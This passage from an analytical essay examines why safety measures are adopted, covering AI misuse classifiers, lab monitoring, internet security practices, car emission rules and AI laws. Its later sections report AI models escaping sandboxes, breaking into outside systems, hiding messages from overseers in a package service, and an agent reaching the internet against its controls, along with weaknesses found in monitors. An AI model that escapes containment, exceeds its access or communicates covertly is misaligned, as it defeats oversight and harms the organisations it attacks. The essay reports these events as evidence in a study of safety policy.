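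Thresholds can also fail on new data. Gao set thresholds to produce false alarms in at most 10% of cases, but two monitors produced them in 18.7% and 20.0% of test cases. The test was small, and Gao doesn't argue that probes fail in general. In two of the four settings, probes noticeably improved detection when false alarms had to be rare.

The chance of a false alarm also grows over a long task. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it checks an agent, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks is 40%. Likewise, in chat, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests at a refusal rate of 0.05% has about a 39% chance of at least one refusal.

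Large labs have an advantage in setting thresholds because they have so much data. By Gao's formula, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%, and about 6,000 to be equally confident that it keeps them below 0.05%. A lab can collect that many ordinary requests quickly, but a small company with a specialised agent might need months.

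### Classifiers came before the price fell

Anthropic deployed misuse classifiers before a version with lower compute overhead was available. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with the classifiers turned on. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes their compute overhead as "moderate". The company was still deciding whether its safety policy required them for this model, but it could not rule that out and chose to be cautious. It also wanted practice with the classifiers before it was certain to need them.

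Anthropic deployed classifiers in May 2025 and did not try the final redesign on real traffic until December 2025, when the new system only recorded what it would have blocked. The fall in overhead to 1% therefore cannot explain why Anthropic adopted classifiers. An earlier reduction may have helped, since the company had judged its first prototype too expensive to be practical.

Anthropic's first deployment of the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research. Limiting the subject reduced mistaken refusals but did less to reduce compute, because a classifier still has to process a conversation to identify its subject.

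Releasing the model may have been worth far more to Anthropic than the classifiers cost. Suppose a new model would bring in $300 million a month and cost $100 million a month to run. A 23.7% overhead would add $23.7 million a month, while delaying the release until the classifiers became cheaper would forgo $200 million a month in profit. If the lab will not release the model without classifiers, the private benefit B in the adoption formula includes the profit from the release, and the adoption threshold is very high.

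### What changed after the price fell

Anthropic extended its classifiers to more subjects in 2026. In February, a month after publishing the redesign, the company released Claude Opus 4.6 with probes to detect cyber misuse, as Fortune (2026) reported. Cyber Security News reported six new probes. Six separate systems with the original overhead could have increased compute use by as much as 142%, although one classifier might have handled several kinds of misuse. Six probes add almost no compute until they pass a case to a system that uses more.

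The probes' low overhead thus made wider coverage more practical, but Anthropic gave a different reason for it. The company presented the new controls as a response to the model's greater skill at finding security flaws. It also warned that blocking suspicious traffic would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work", according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

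Coverage widened again in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a considerably more capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request for four kinds of use:

- offensive hacking
- much of professional biology, such as virology and drug design
- attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model
- some of the engineering behind frontier AI models

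Anthropic deliberately made these classifiers overcautious. They blocked almost all biology questions at first, and the company allowed a much larger margin for error on cybersecurity than in any earlier release. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. At 20 requests per session, a refusal rate of 0.05% per request would affect about 1% of sessions, so Fable 5's classifiers may have intervened several times as often as the 2025 figures suggest.

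The compute overhead had therefore become small, but friction for users had increased. Anthropic reduced the harm of each false alarm by sending most blocked requests to one of its Opus models, so users usually got a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal. A cascade helps a lab in a similar way, because each mistake does less harm and the lab can tolerate more of them.

According to Anthropic, the classifiers still reduce Fable 5's performance on cybersecurity tasks to about that of the older Opus 4.8. This reduction is intended, but it affects defenders as well as attackers. The restriction on AI engineering was especially unpopular. At first, users could not see when it was applied. After researchers complained, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic made the restriction visible and warned that false alarms might increase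 while it refined the classifiers.

Anthropic also spent more on engineering. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch, doubling the number of people working on these safeguards. The 1% figure excludes this work. By mid-2026, staff time and lost usefulness were probably much larger parts of the total cost C than compute was.

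Anthropic accepted this drawback because it wanted to release the model quickly. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, the company traded a time-to-deployment tax for a performance tax, which it could reduce after launch. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Specialists in fields such as virology still could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

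Government pressure also changed the classifiers within weeks of launch. On June 12, the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model and trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding more often. The compute needed to run the classifiers had not suddenly changed that month, so it cannot explain the stricter setting.

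The fall in overhead most plausibly removed compute as a reason to keep coverage narrow. Anthropic's reason to widen it was that its models had become more capable. Checking whether the company also added low-overhead probes to older and weaker models, for which the danger had not increased, would help separate the two effects.

### Other labs

OpenAI used its own cascade in 2025. In OpenAI's description, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, a fast first classifier decides whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute checks the conversations that are. The first classifier looks for the subject rather than for attempts to get around the safeguards, so a student with ordinary biology homework could trigger the second. The student wouldn't notice if the second classifier correctly judged the request harmless.

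OpenAI's description doesn't give an overhead, so we can't tell whether the company expanded its checks as they got cheaper. At Google, Kramár and colleagues compare the cost of a probe with that of a language-model classifier, but not with the total cost of running Gemini. They do say that separate classifiers on requests and answers had become standard for frontier models, citing 2025 safety documents from Anthropic and Google. Anthropic was therefore not the only lab to start using classifiers before probes made them so cheap.

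Published research may have helped the cheaper design spread. Google's researchers built on McKenzie and colleagues' probes and on Anthropic's 2025 study of probes, and they wrote up their work as a case study for other labs. Another lab can copy the method but not the finished probe, because a probe's weights work only with the activations of the model it was trained on. Each lab therefore has to pay for its own training data and testing, and repeat some of that work whenever it replaces its model.

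## Cheap safety measures that were not widely adopted

A probe can screen a lab's traffic for almost no extra compute, but older security measures did not spread widely just because they were inexpensive. Signed domain records, multi-factor login and the filtering of forged network addresses have been free or nearly free for years, and many of the people who could use them still don't.

### Signed domain records

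When someone opens example.org, a server called a resolver, usually run by their internet provider, looks up the site's network address in the DNS. Qrator's *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026) explains that the DNS dates from the 1980s and originally had no authentication, so an attacker on the route could send back the address of a different server. DNSSEC lets a domain's owner sign its records. The registry that runs .org publishes a fingerprint of the owner's key, and the resolver uses that fingerprint to check the signature.

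The software for signing is free. Uptake depends a great deal on what one counts:

| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Lookups through a resolver that checks signatures, 2025 | 36% |
| Domains with a key fingerprint at their registry, 2025 | 7% |
| Signed domains under generic endings such as .com | 4.7% |
| The same, among popular sites only | 12.6% |
| Lookups at Cloudflare's public resolver that were for signed domains, September 2026 | 10.36% |
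| Lookups there that were validated end to end, September 2026 | 0.54% |

The first two figures come from the APNIC Blog's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), the next two from whisper.security, and the last two from *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026*. HTTPS is about as old as DNSSEC and covers nearly all web traffic.

CircleID points out that the 36% mostly reflects choices by internet providers, while the 7% reflects choices by domain owners. A provider that turns on checking does so for all its customers at once, so national figures are often very high or very low. In March 2025, APNIC (2025), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, put checking at 95% in Iceland and 85% in New Zealand. It was 10% in Portugal and 9% in Romania, which APNIC listed among the places where providers were turning it off.

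An internet provider can have a good reason to turn off DNSSEC checks. About one signed domain in 25 has faulty records that fail the check. Customers of a provider that checks can't open those sites, and they blame the provider because the sites still work for customers of providers that don't check. Domain owners also gain little from signing, because it protects only visitors whose resolvers check, and HTTPS already exposes most impostors because they lack a valid certificate. Browsers warn people about unencrypted pages but show nothing when a domain is unsigned, so hardly any visitors ask for DNSSEC.

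Setup is also awkward because the owner usually has to copy the key's fingerprint by hand from one company's website to another's, and again whenever the key changes. A mistake can take the domain offline for many visitors, and the outage can continue after the owner corrects the mistake because resolvers store old records.

Automation can remove most of this work. The owner's DNS company publishes the new fingerprint in a signed record, and the registry checks it against the existing key and installs it. Several national registries, including the Swiss, Czech and Swedish ones, already do this. Generic endings such as .com need approval from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, and .com alone has 159.4 million domains, 42% of the world's total. Under guidelines that engineers wrote to help win that approval, registries should reject any update that would break a domain, and resolvers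 should store a changed record for only 5–15 minutes at first so that owners can quickly undo a mistake.

According to APNIC Blog, DNSSEC tools have improved massively, but adoption has risen only slowly. This counts only partly against the claim that falling costs increase adoption, because most domain owners still can't get the improvement that would save them the most work.

Requirements have worked much faster. ICANN's contracts require new top-level domains to sign their own records with DNSSEC, and about 92% of all top-level domains do. Below that level, where owners can choose, APNIC Labs cites signing rates from 0% to 60% depending on the top-level domain. Some registries with high rates, including the Dutch one, gave the companies that sell domains a discount on each signed domain. DNSSEC therefore had a negative price for those sellers, so the high rates are some evidence that financial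 incentives affect adoption.

### Multi-factor login

Multi-factor login requires proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. The apps that generate these codes are free, and a 2023 Microsoft study of its business customers found that multi-factor login cut the risk of a hijacked account by more than 99%. But Twitter reported that only 2.3% of its active accounts had it turned on in the second half of 2020.

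The main drawback of login codes is inconvenience, which can outweigh the benefit for an individual user. Suppose someone spends 15 seconds entering a code on 250 days a year, or about an hour in total. If they have a 1% chance each year of losing 20 hours to a hijacked account, the codes save them an average of 12 minutes a year. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley made a similar argument in 2009, writing that users who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. If the service remembers the device and asks for a code only once a month, entering codes takes three minutes a year, which is less time than they save. People also worry about losing their phone and being locked out.

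Some of the benefit of multi-factor login goes to people other than the account holder. A thief who takes over one GitHub account can add malicious code to software that thousands of companies use. In May 2022, GitHub said that about 16.5% of its active users used multi-factor login, and announced that it would require everyone who contributed code to use it. In 2024, it reported that almost 95% of the contributors who had received the requirement in 2023 had complied.

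The two percentages cover different groups, so comparing them overstates the rise. GitHub put the increase among all active contributors at 54%. During the rollout it also introduced passkeys, which made logging in a little easier by letting people use a fingerprint or a phone's screen lock. But the codes had always been free, so a fall in price can't explain why so many people turned them on within a year of being told to.

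Turning a safety measure on by default also works. Google turned on two-step login for more than 150 million people in late 2021 and found that account hijackings in that group fell by half. It started with accounts that already had a backup way to log in, which reduced the risk of locking people out.

### Filtering forged network addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's network address, which the sender can forge. An attacker can send small requests to many servers using a victim's address, and the servers' replies flood the victim. If each 60-byte request draws a 3,000-byte reply, the victim receives 50 times as much data as the attacker sent.

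The operator of the attacker's network can easily prevent this. It knows which addresses its customers have, so it can set its routers to drop outgoing packets with any other source address. The victim's network can't do the same, because the packets that reach it come from real servers with genuine addresses. Internet engineers made outgoing filters a recommended practice in 2000. Most routers can apply them without new equipment, so setting them up mainly takes an engineer's time.

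CAIDA, a research group at the University of California San Diego, tests whether networks block outgoing packets with forged source addresses, using a program that volunteers run inside their own networks. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks it tested let these packets out. The volunteers are not a random sample, and the share may have changed since, but the recommendation to block such packets was already 19 years old.

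The usual explanation is an externality, since the network that installs the filter does the work of protecting people on other networks. A mistake also hurts the network's own customers. For example, if a company buys internet access from two providers, a strict filter would drop legitimate packets sent through one provider with an address from the other. Outsiders can't easily test whether a network filters, so few operators lose business or face criticism for not filtering.

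But CAIDA also tested whether networks blocked incoming packets with forged addresses from inside the network, and at least two-thirds of the tested networks did not. Blocking these packets protects the operator's own systems and only requires the operator to recognise its own addresses. If externalities were the whole problem, this filter should have been the more common of the two. Many operators had probably never thought about it, or did not want to reconfigure a working router.

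CAIDA told operators about the problems it found, but this helped only a little. By 2019 they had fixed 352 blocks of 256 addresses each, while about ten times as many remained open. Most home routers rewrite the sender's address on every outgoing packet so that a household can share one connection, and this usually removes a forged address too. Only 6.4% of the address blocks that CAIDA tested behind such routers let forged packets out. That share counts blocks rather than whole networks, so it isn't directly comparable with the quarter above, but it fits the pattern that people rarely go without a protection that comes with something they already use.

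### Publishing results and letting outsiders test

AI labs also have safety practices that use little compute. Once a lab has tested a model for dangerous abilities, it needs almost no compute to publish the results. Yet in mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared seven labs and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August.

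Disclosure may even have declined. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The researchers also changed the questions and the list of companies, which may have caused part of the fall. But publishing a document did not become harder that year, and the price of compute can't explain an 81-point gap between two companies.

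Outside testing is uneven too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which the nonprofit, which evaluates frontier models, assessed whether AI agents inside labs could start running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how it monitored its agents.

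The terms of the pilot show that the labs worried about what would become public. Any of them could withdraw without the public finding out, and each could remove or anonymise its own unpublished information. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also thanked the labs' staff for their substantial effort. Taking part therefore required staff time and risked embarrassment, neither of which depends much on compute.

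Disclosure can also help competitors. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews in October 2026. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing that information could plausibly hurt Anthropic commercially, since the assessment covered how much AI speeds up its own research. But readers can't check whether every redaction was necessary, and a lab could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing.

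A lab that writes down a weakness in its safeguards also takes a legal risk, because it may later have to give that document to someone who is suing it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has listed the company's extensive reports on its models among safety steps that were commercially costly, according to a summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei was answering a critic, so he had a reason to stress the cost.

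### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

How labs monitor their own use of their models is harder to compare, because outsiders see only what each lab reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's monitoring in an appendix, which lists automated checks that run after the fact, sandboxes, and classifiers that can block an action.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of that report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect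 a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments did not change their conclusions. In an earlier review, from March, METR (2026) had raised a similar concern about Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.

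None of this shows why the monitoring was weak. Anthropic may have found better monitoring too expensive, had too few people working on it, or not known how to build a monitor that would catch more. The review is good evidence that public documents can make a lab's monitoring look better than it is, which is a problem for any comparison of labs that relies on those documents.

Other disclosures from the same months suggest that staff attention was a limiting factor. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic revealed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers. A classifier that adds only 1% to computing costs may still need someone to check regularly that it is working.

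Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which a configuration mistake connected Claude models to the open internet, and the models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only after discovering a missed set of transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review.

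Anthropic doesn't give the cost of this scan. If each review by Claude had cost one cent, the second stage would have cost $92,000, compared with $4.8 million for reviewing every transcript. Either sum is small for a frontier lab, so the cost of compute probably did not stop Anthropic from looking earlier, at least for a problem this easy to recognise. Detecting a model that subtly undermines its task would take much more than a search for web addresses. Preparing for METR's visit also led Anthropic to find the missing transcripts, a benefit of outside testing that is easy to overlook when weighing its cost.

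A lab that reports such failures can look worse than one that doesn't. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was able to discuss a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources in *Anthropic Risk Report* because Anthropic had disclosed it, and no one could write the same article about a lab that publishes nothing. The reputational gain R from disclosure can therefore be negative in the adoption formula, B + P + R ≥ C.

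### Were these measures ever cheap?

Someone who believes that cost drives adoption can reply that none of these measures was cheap, because the price that stayed near zero was only one part of C. DNSSEC is free to install but can take a website offline. Login codes take time and can lock people out. Disclosure uses no compute but reveals secrets and raises the risk of lawsuits.

Much of this is right, and it is a useful correction for anyone who judges a safeguard only by its compute overhead, but it does not cover every case. The filter that protects an operator's own network is at least as easy to install as the one that protects other networks, yet fewer networks had it. GitHub's contributors faced about the same friction before and after the requirement, and most of the change came from the prospect of losing access, which belongs in P.

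The reply cannot be refuted if the only evidence for a hidden cost is that people did not adopt the measure, because any outcome can then be explained by saying the cost was too high or low enough. It also cannot be refuted if "cost" includes a lack of benefit. For example, a site owner who ignores DNSSEC because no visitor wants it has a low benefit (B). Making DNSSEC even cheaper would not help much, but a browser warning might.

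To avoid this, anyone who blames low adoption on a hidden cost has to name that cost beforehand, measure it without looking at adoption, and predict what will happen when it falls. Hours of setup, support requests, outages and legal fees can all be measured. Automated DNSSEC for .com would be a good test if ICANN approves it. If manual work is the main obstacle, the share of domains that are signed should rise well above its present 5% or so within a few years, as HTTPS use did among small sites once certificates became free and automatic. If the share barely rises, the obstacle was probably lack of demand.

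The national registries that already automate DNSSEC can't settle the question, because most are in countries where signing was common anyway.

METR or another evaluator could run a similar test on AI labs by offering every lab the same contract, with strict protection for trade secrets and a fixed limit on staff time. If labs that had refused outside testing then agreed, confidentiality and effort were real obstacles. If they still refused, it would have to be because they wanted to avoid what the testers might find.

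## What rules, commitments and incidents achieve at a given cost

A lab may adopt a safeguard whose cost has not fallen if the lab becomes willing to pay more for it. In the adoption formula, a legal duty raises the expected penalty P, a public commitment raises the reputational gain R, and an incident raises the lab's estimate of the private benefit B.

Suppose a monitoring system costs a lab $200 million a year. The lab believes it has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $5 billion, and that the monitor would prevent it. The private benefit is $50 million, so the lab goes without the monitor. Any of these could change its decision:

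- A law with a $900 million fine and a one-in-five chance of enforcement adds $180 million, which is enough. With a one-in-ten chance, it isn't.
- A public promise is enough if breaking it would cost the lab at least $150 million in lost contracts and staff.
- A near miss may lead the lab to put the chance of an accident at 5%. The private benefit then rises to $250 million, although the monitor itself is no better or cheaper.

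Rules, commitments and incidents have all contributed to the adoption of safety measures. The White House ordered federal agencies to use HTTPS, Anthropic ran its first classifiers under its own safety policy, and Spectre made site isolation more valuable to Google. They differ in how long they last. A rule stays in force until someone repeals it, while a company can rewrite its own policy at any time, and the alarm after an incident may fade.

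### Car exhaust and the catalytic converter

In 1970, the US Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, explain that Congress deliberately set limits that existing technology could not meet, an approach economists call technology-forcing regulation.

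Carmakers had little reason to clean up exhaust on their own, because most of the harm fell on people other than the buyer. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* quotes the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, who wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not pay more for cleaner cars.

Cars met the limits with catalytic converters, chambers in the exhaust pipe where a coating of precious metal turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Invention & Technology's *Doing The Impossible* describes a researcher at Engelhard who had already succeeded with converters for forklift trucks, but that market was too small to pay for his research. In cars, lead from the petrol ruined an experimental converter after 12,000 miles, and he was sure nobody would pay $150 for a new one each time. The results with unleaded petrol were excellent, but Engelhard's main customers were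 petroleum companies, and it did not want to push them too hard.

The government put pressure on carmakers by limiting emissions, and in 1974 it also began to require unleaded petrol in new cars with converters, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes. The fuel rule mattered because a carmaker could not have solved the lead problem alone.

The limits took effect much later than Congress had planned. The table shows the federal limits in grams per mile.

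| Model year | Unburned fuel | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any controls | 8.7 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 1970 | 4.1 | 34 | No limit |
| Original plan for 1975–76 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1975, actual | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1980, actual | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981, actual | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 1994, actual | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The limit on unburned fuel took effect five years late, the one on carbon monoxide six, and the one on nitrogen oxides eighteen. Even after the carbon monoxide limit took effect, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let about a third of petrol cars from 1981 and 1982 exceed it.

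The law allowed the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year if carmakers could not meet them. Five manufacturers applied for a suspension, according to EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), and interim limits followed. To judge such requests, the EPA had to know what was technically possible, and the industry was a poor source. Vinsel writes in *Establishing the State of the Art* that a legal settlement had barred the carmakers from sharing emissions research since 1969, which left an information vacuum. Chrysler spent only 10–16% as much as General Motors or Ford on emissions research, and some suspected it of stalling. A firm in that position can gain from being unprepared, because its failure to meet the limits strengthens the case for a delay.

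The weakened rule still led almost all manufacturers to install converters. Its interim limits for carbon monoxide and unburned fuel were about 83% below the emissions of an uncontrolled car, and selling a car that broke them carried a fine of up to $10,000. Chen and colleagues estimate that emissions equipment on a 1981 car cost $875–1,350 in 2002 dollars, so the maximum fine was at least seven times the cost of complying, even before adjusting the fine for inflation.

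### Did the rule make clean cars cheaper?

Before the limits took effect, carmakers overestimated the cost of meeting them, and regulators underestimated it by a smaller margin. A government that had relied on its own figures would have promised voters too much.

The cost per car rose until 1981, as the limits tightened, and then fell slightly up to 1994, while the limits stayed almost the same. The later fall is modest evidence that manufacturers got better at making the equipment. The rule mainly turned a device that hardly anybody could sell into standard equipment. Buyers barely noticed the expense, and Chen and colleagues could not reliably detect it in car prices, which also reflected oil shocks, recessions and the companies' own pricing strategies.

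There is better evidence that the rule drove innovation. *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) compared patents on emission controls with the rules in force between 1970 and 1998, and found that both carmakers and their suppliers responded with more advanced technology. A case study by Tao describes how one supplier, the precious metals company Johnson Matthey, entered an unfamiliar market because it expected the EPA's limits to create demand. However, patent counts measure invention, not savings, and California had stricter limits for much of this period, so not all of the innovation can be attributed to the federal rule.

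Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power station smoke and concluded that regulation did more to induce invention than public research spending did. Firms also responded to expected rules before they arrived. It is less clear whether the equipment became cheaper, since the study that Jaffe and colleagues reviewed found no sign that it had.

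In both industries, firms adopted the technology because they had to, and any savings came afterward, from making a lot of it. This is roughly the reverse of the order the cost claim assumes.

A mandate alone does not ensure timely adoption, as the history of airbags shows. In 1970, federal regulators ordered carmakers to provide automatic crash protection for front seats by July 1973, with airbags in mind. Airbags did not become compulsory in every new car until the 1998 model year. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call the two mandates close to an ideal natural experiment because they applied to the same companies in the same country and decade.

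Its result has two possible explanations. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) stress how the agencies implemented the rules. In earlier work, which Lee and colleagues summarise, they argued that the EPA was more credible because long delays to its limits needed an act of Congress, while the safety agency could delay its own rules. Lee and colleagues suspect that this neglects the technology, which carmakers and suppliers had to develop together. Both could be right, because a carmaker that expects a delay has less reason to pay for difficult engineering.

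### What the AI laws require

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are the main laws that apply specifically to frontier models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties for frontier labs | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents |
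| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation |

The EU also has a code of practice that labs can sign to show that they meet their legal duties. Signatories write a safety and security framework and report to the EU's AI Office on each model it covers. A lab that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show in another way that it meets them. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU has also been able to order a model off its market since August 2026.

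For a lab with $30 billion in revenue, the highest EU fine would be $900 million. If the lab saw a one-in-ten chance of paying it, P would be $90 million. The same chance of one fine under California's SB 53 would add $100,000 to P, which is less than almost any serious safeguard costs. SB 53 therefore has to work mainly through reputation, by making labs publish information that customers, journalists and courts can use. It also fines labs for breaking their own frameworks, which gives a cautious lab a reason to promise less.

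The US federal government used a stronger tool in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and train a stricter classifier. A lab that can't sell its best model may lose more in a day than California's highest fine for a violation, so Anthropic's quick response is not surprising. But the government was reacting to a reported weakness in one model, and other labs could not have learned from its action what they had to do.

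The clearest change after the laws was in labs' documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models as both laws define them. It applies to models that outside customers use and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade oversight. Safeguards that a lab demonstrably added because of either law are harder to find. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI extended its monitoring only after the breakout.

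### Promises that labs kept, missed and rewrote

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts 12 companies that had published one, or 60% if all 20 are the right comparison. It assesses these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It also observes that new laws increasingly build on the frameworks, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty.

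Labs have also weakened their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links safeguards to a model's abilities. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody while its competitors carried on. Such changes would be expected in a race to the bottom, because keeping a promise puts a lab at a greater disadvantage when rivals have not made it, and the gain in reputation may not make up for that.

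OpenAI's framework had an effect in 2026. On August 7, the company decided that its Astra model might have reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability, and began to monitor all of the model's work with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1 and says it requires stronger safeguards. But the rating came a month after the July break-out, so the framework may have added little to what OpenAI would have done anyway.

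Frameworks are vaguest about when a lab may resume after stopping. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a forum post from August 2026, describes how OpenAI withdrew a model from internal use after it got around its sandbox, then restored access weeks later with new monitoring. According to the post, nobody had formalised a standard for that decision, and proposals for one do not specify what counts as adequate protection.

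### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet by using a weak point in an internal service for storing software packages. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face. Agents that were meant to work separately also left messages for each other in the package service.

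OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Then, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18, 2026. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

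OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the incident, it monitored the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. Probes check every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models.

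Only two of the ten hypothetical labs described earlier would have accepted an overhead of 20%. If the monitored work uses a quarter of a lab's compute, that overhead adds only 5% to the lab's total. Almost all of the overhead probably comes from the investigators, because probes add so little. If OpenAI sent 2% of activity to the investigators, investigating it would have to use ten times as much compute as the activity itself to reach 20%.

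The second test came on September 20, when an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's later safety document. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the August procedures gave staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert was a false alarm and otherwise required them to pause at once. OpenAI seems to have missed its own deadline within five weeks of announcing it.

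The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. Together, the two pauses lasted about 25 days, which would be about 14% of the schedule for a lab that releases a major model every six months. Staff and computers can do other work during a pause, however.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access, behind a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. A central system called Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. If Control Room fails, frontier models used for research stop too. These changes don't shorten the time people take to decide, which may well have caused most of the delay in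 September.

KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, discovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October.

Falling costs cannot explain why OpenAI did so much within a few months. Its estimate of the private benefit must have jumped, because it had seen its models attack another company and had learned that its next model was better at hacking. Politics may also have contributed, since the EU gained its enforcement powers in the same month as the new monitoring rules and members of Congress were asking questions. Low costs still helped. If OpenAI had needed a model as large as the one it was monitoring to check every token, the overhead might have been closer to 100%, and the company would probably have monitored less.

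### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot, a Chinese lab, gave up some of its model's ability. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from its training data and its reinforcement learning tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

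| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
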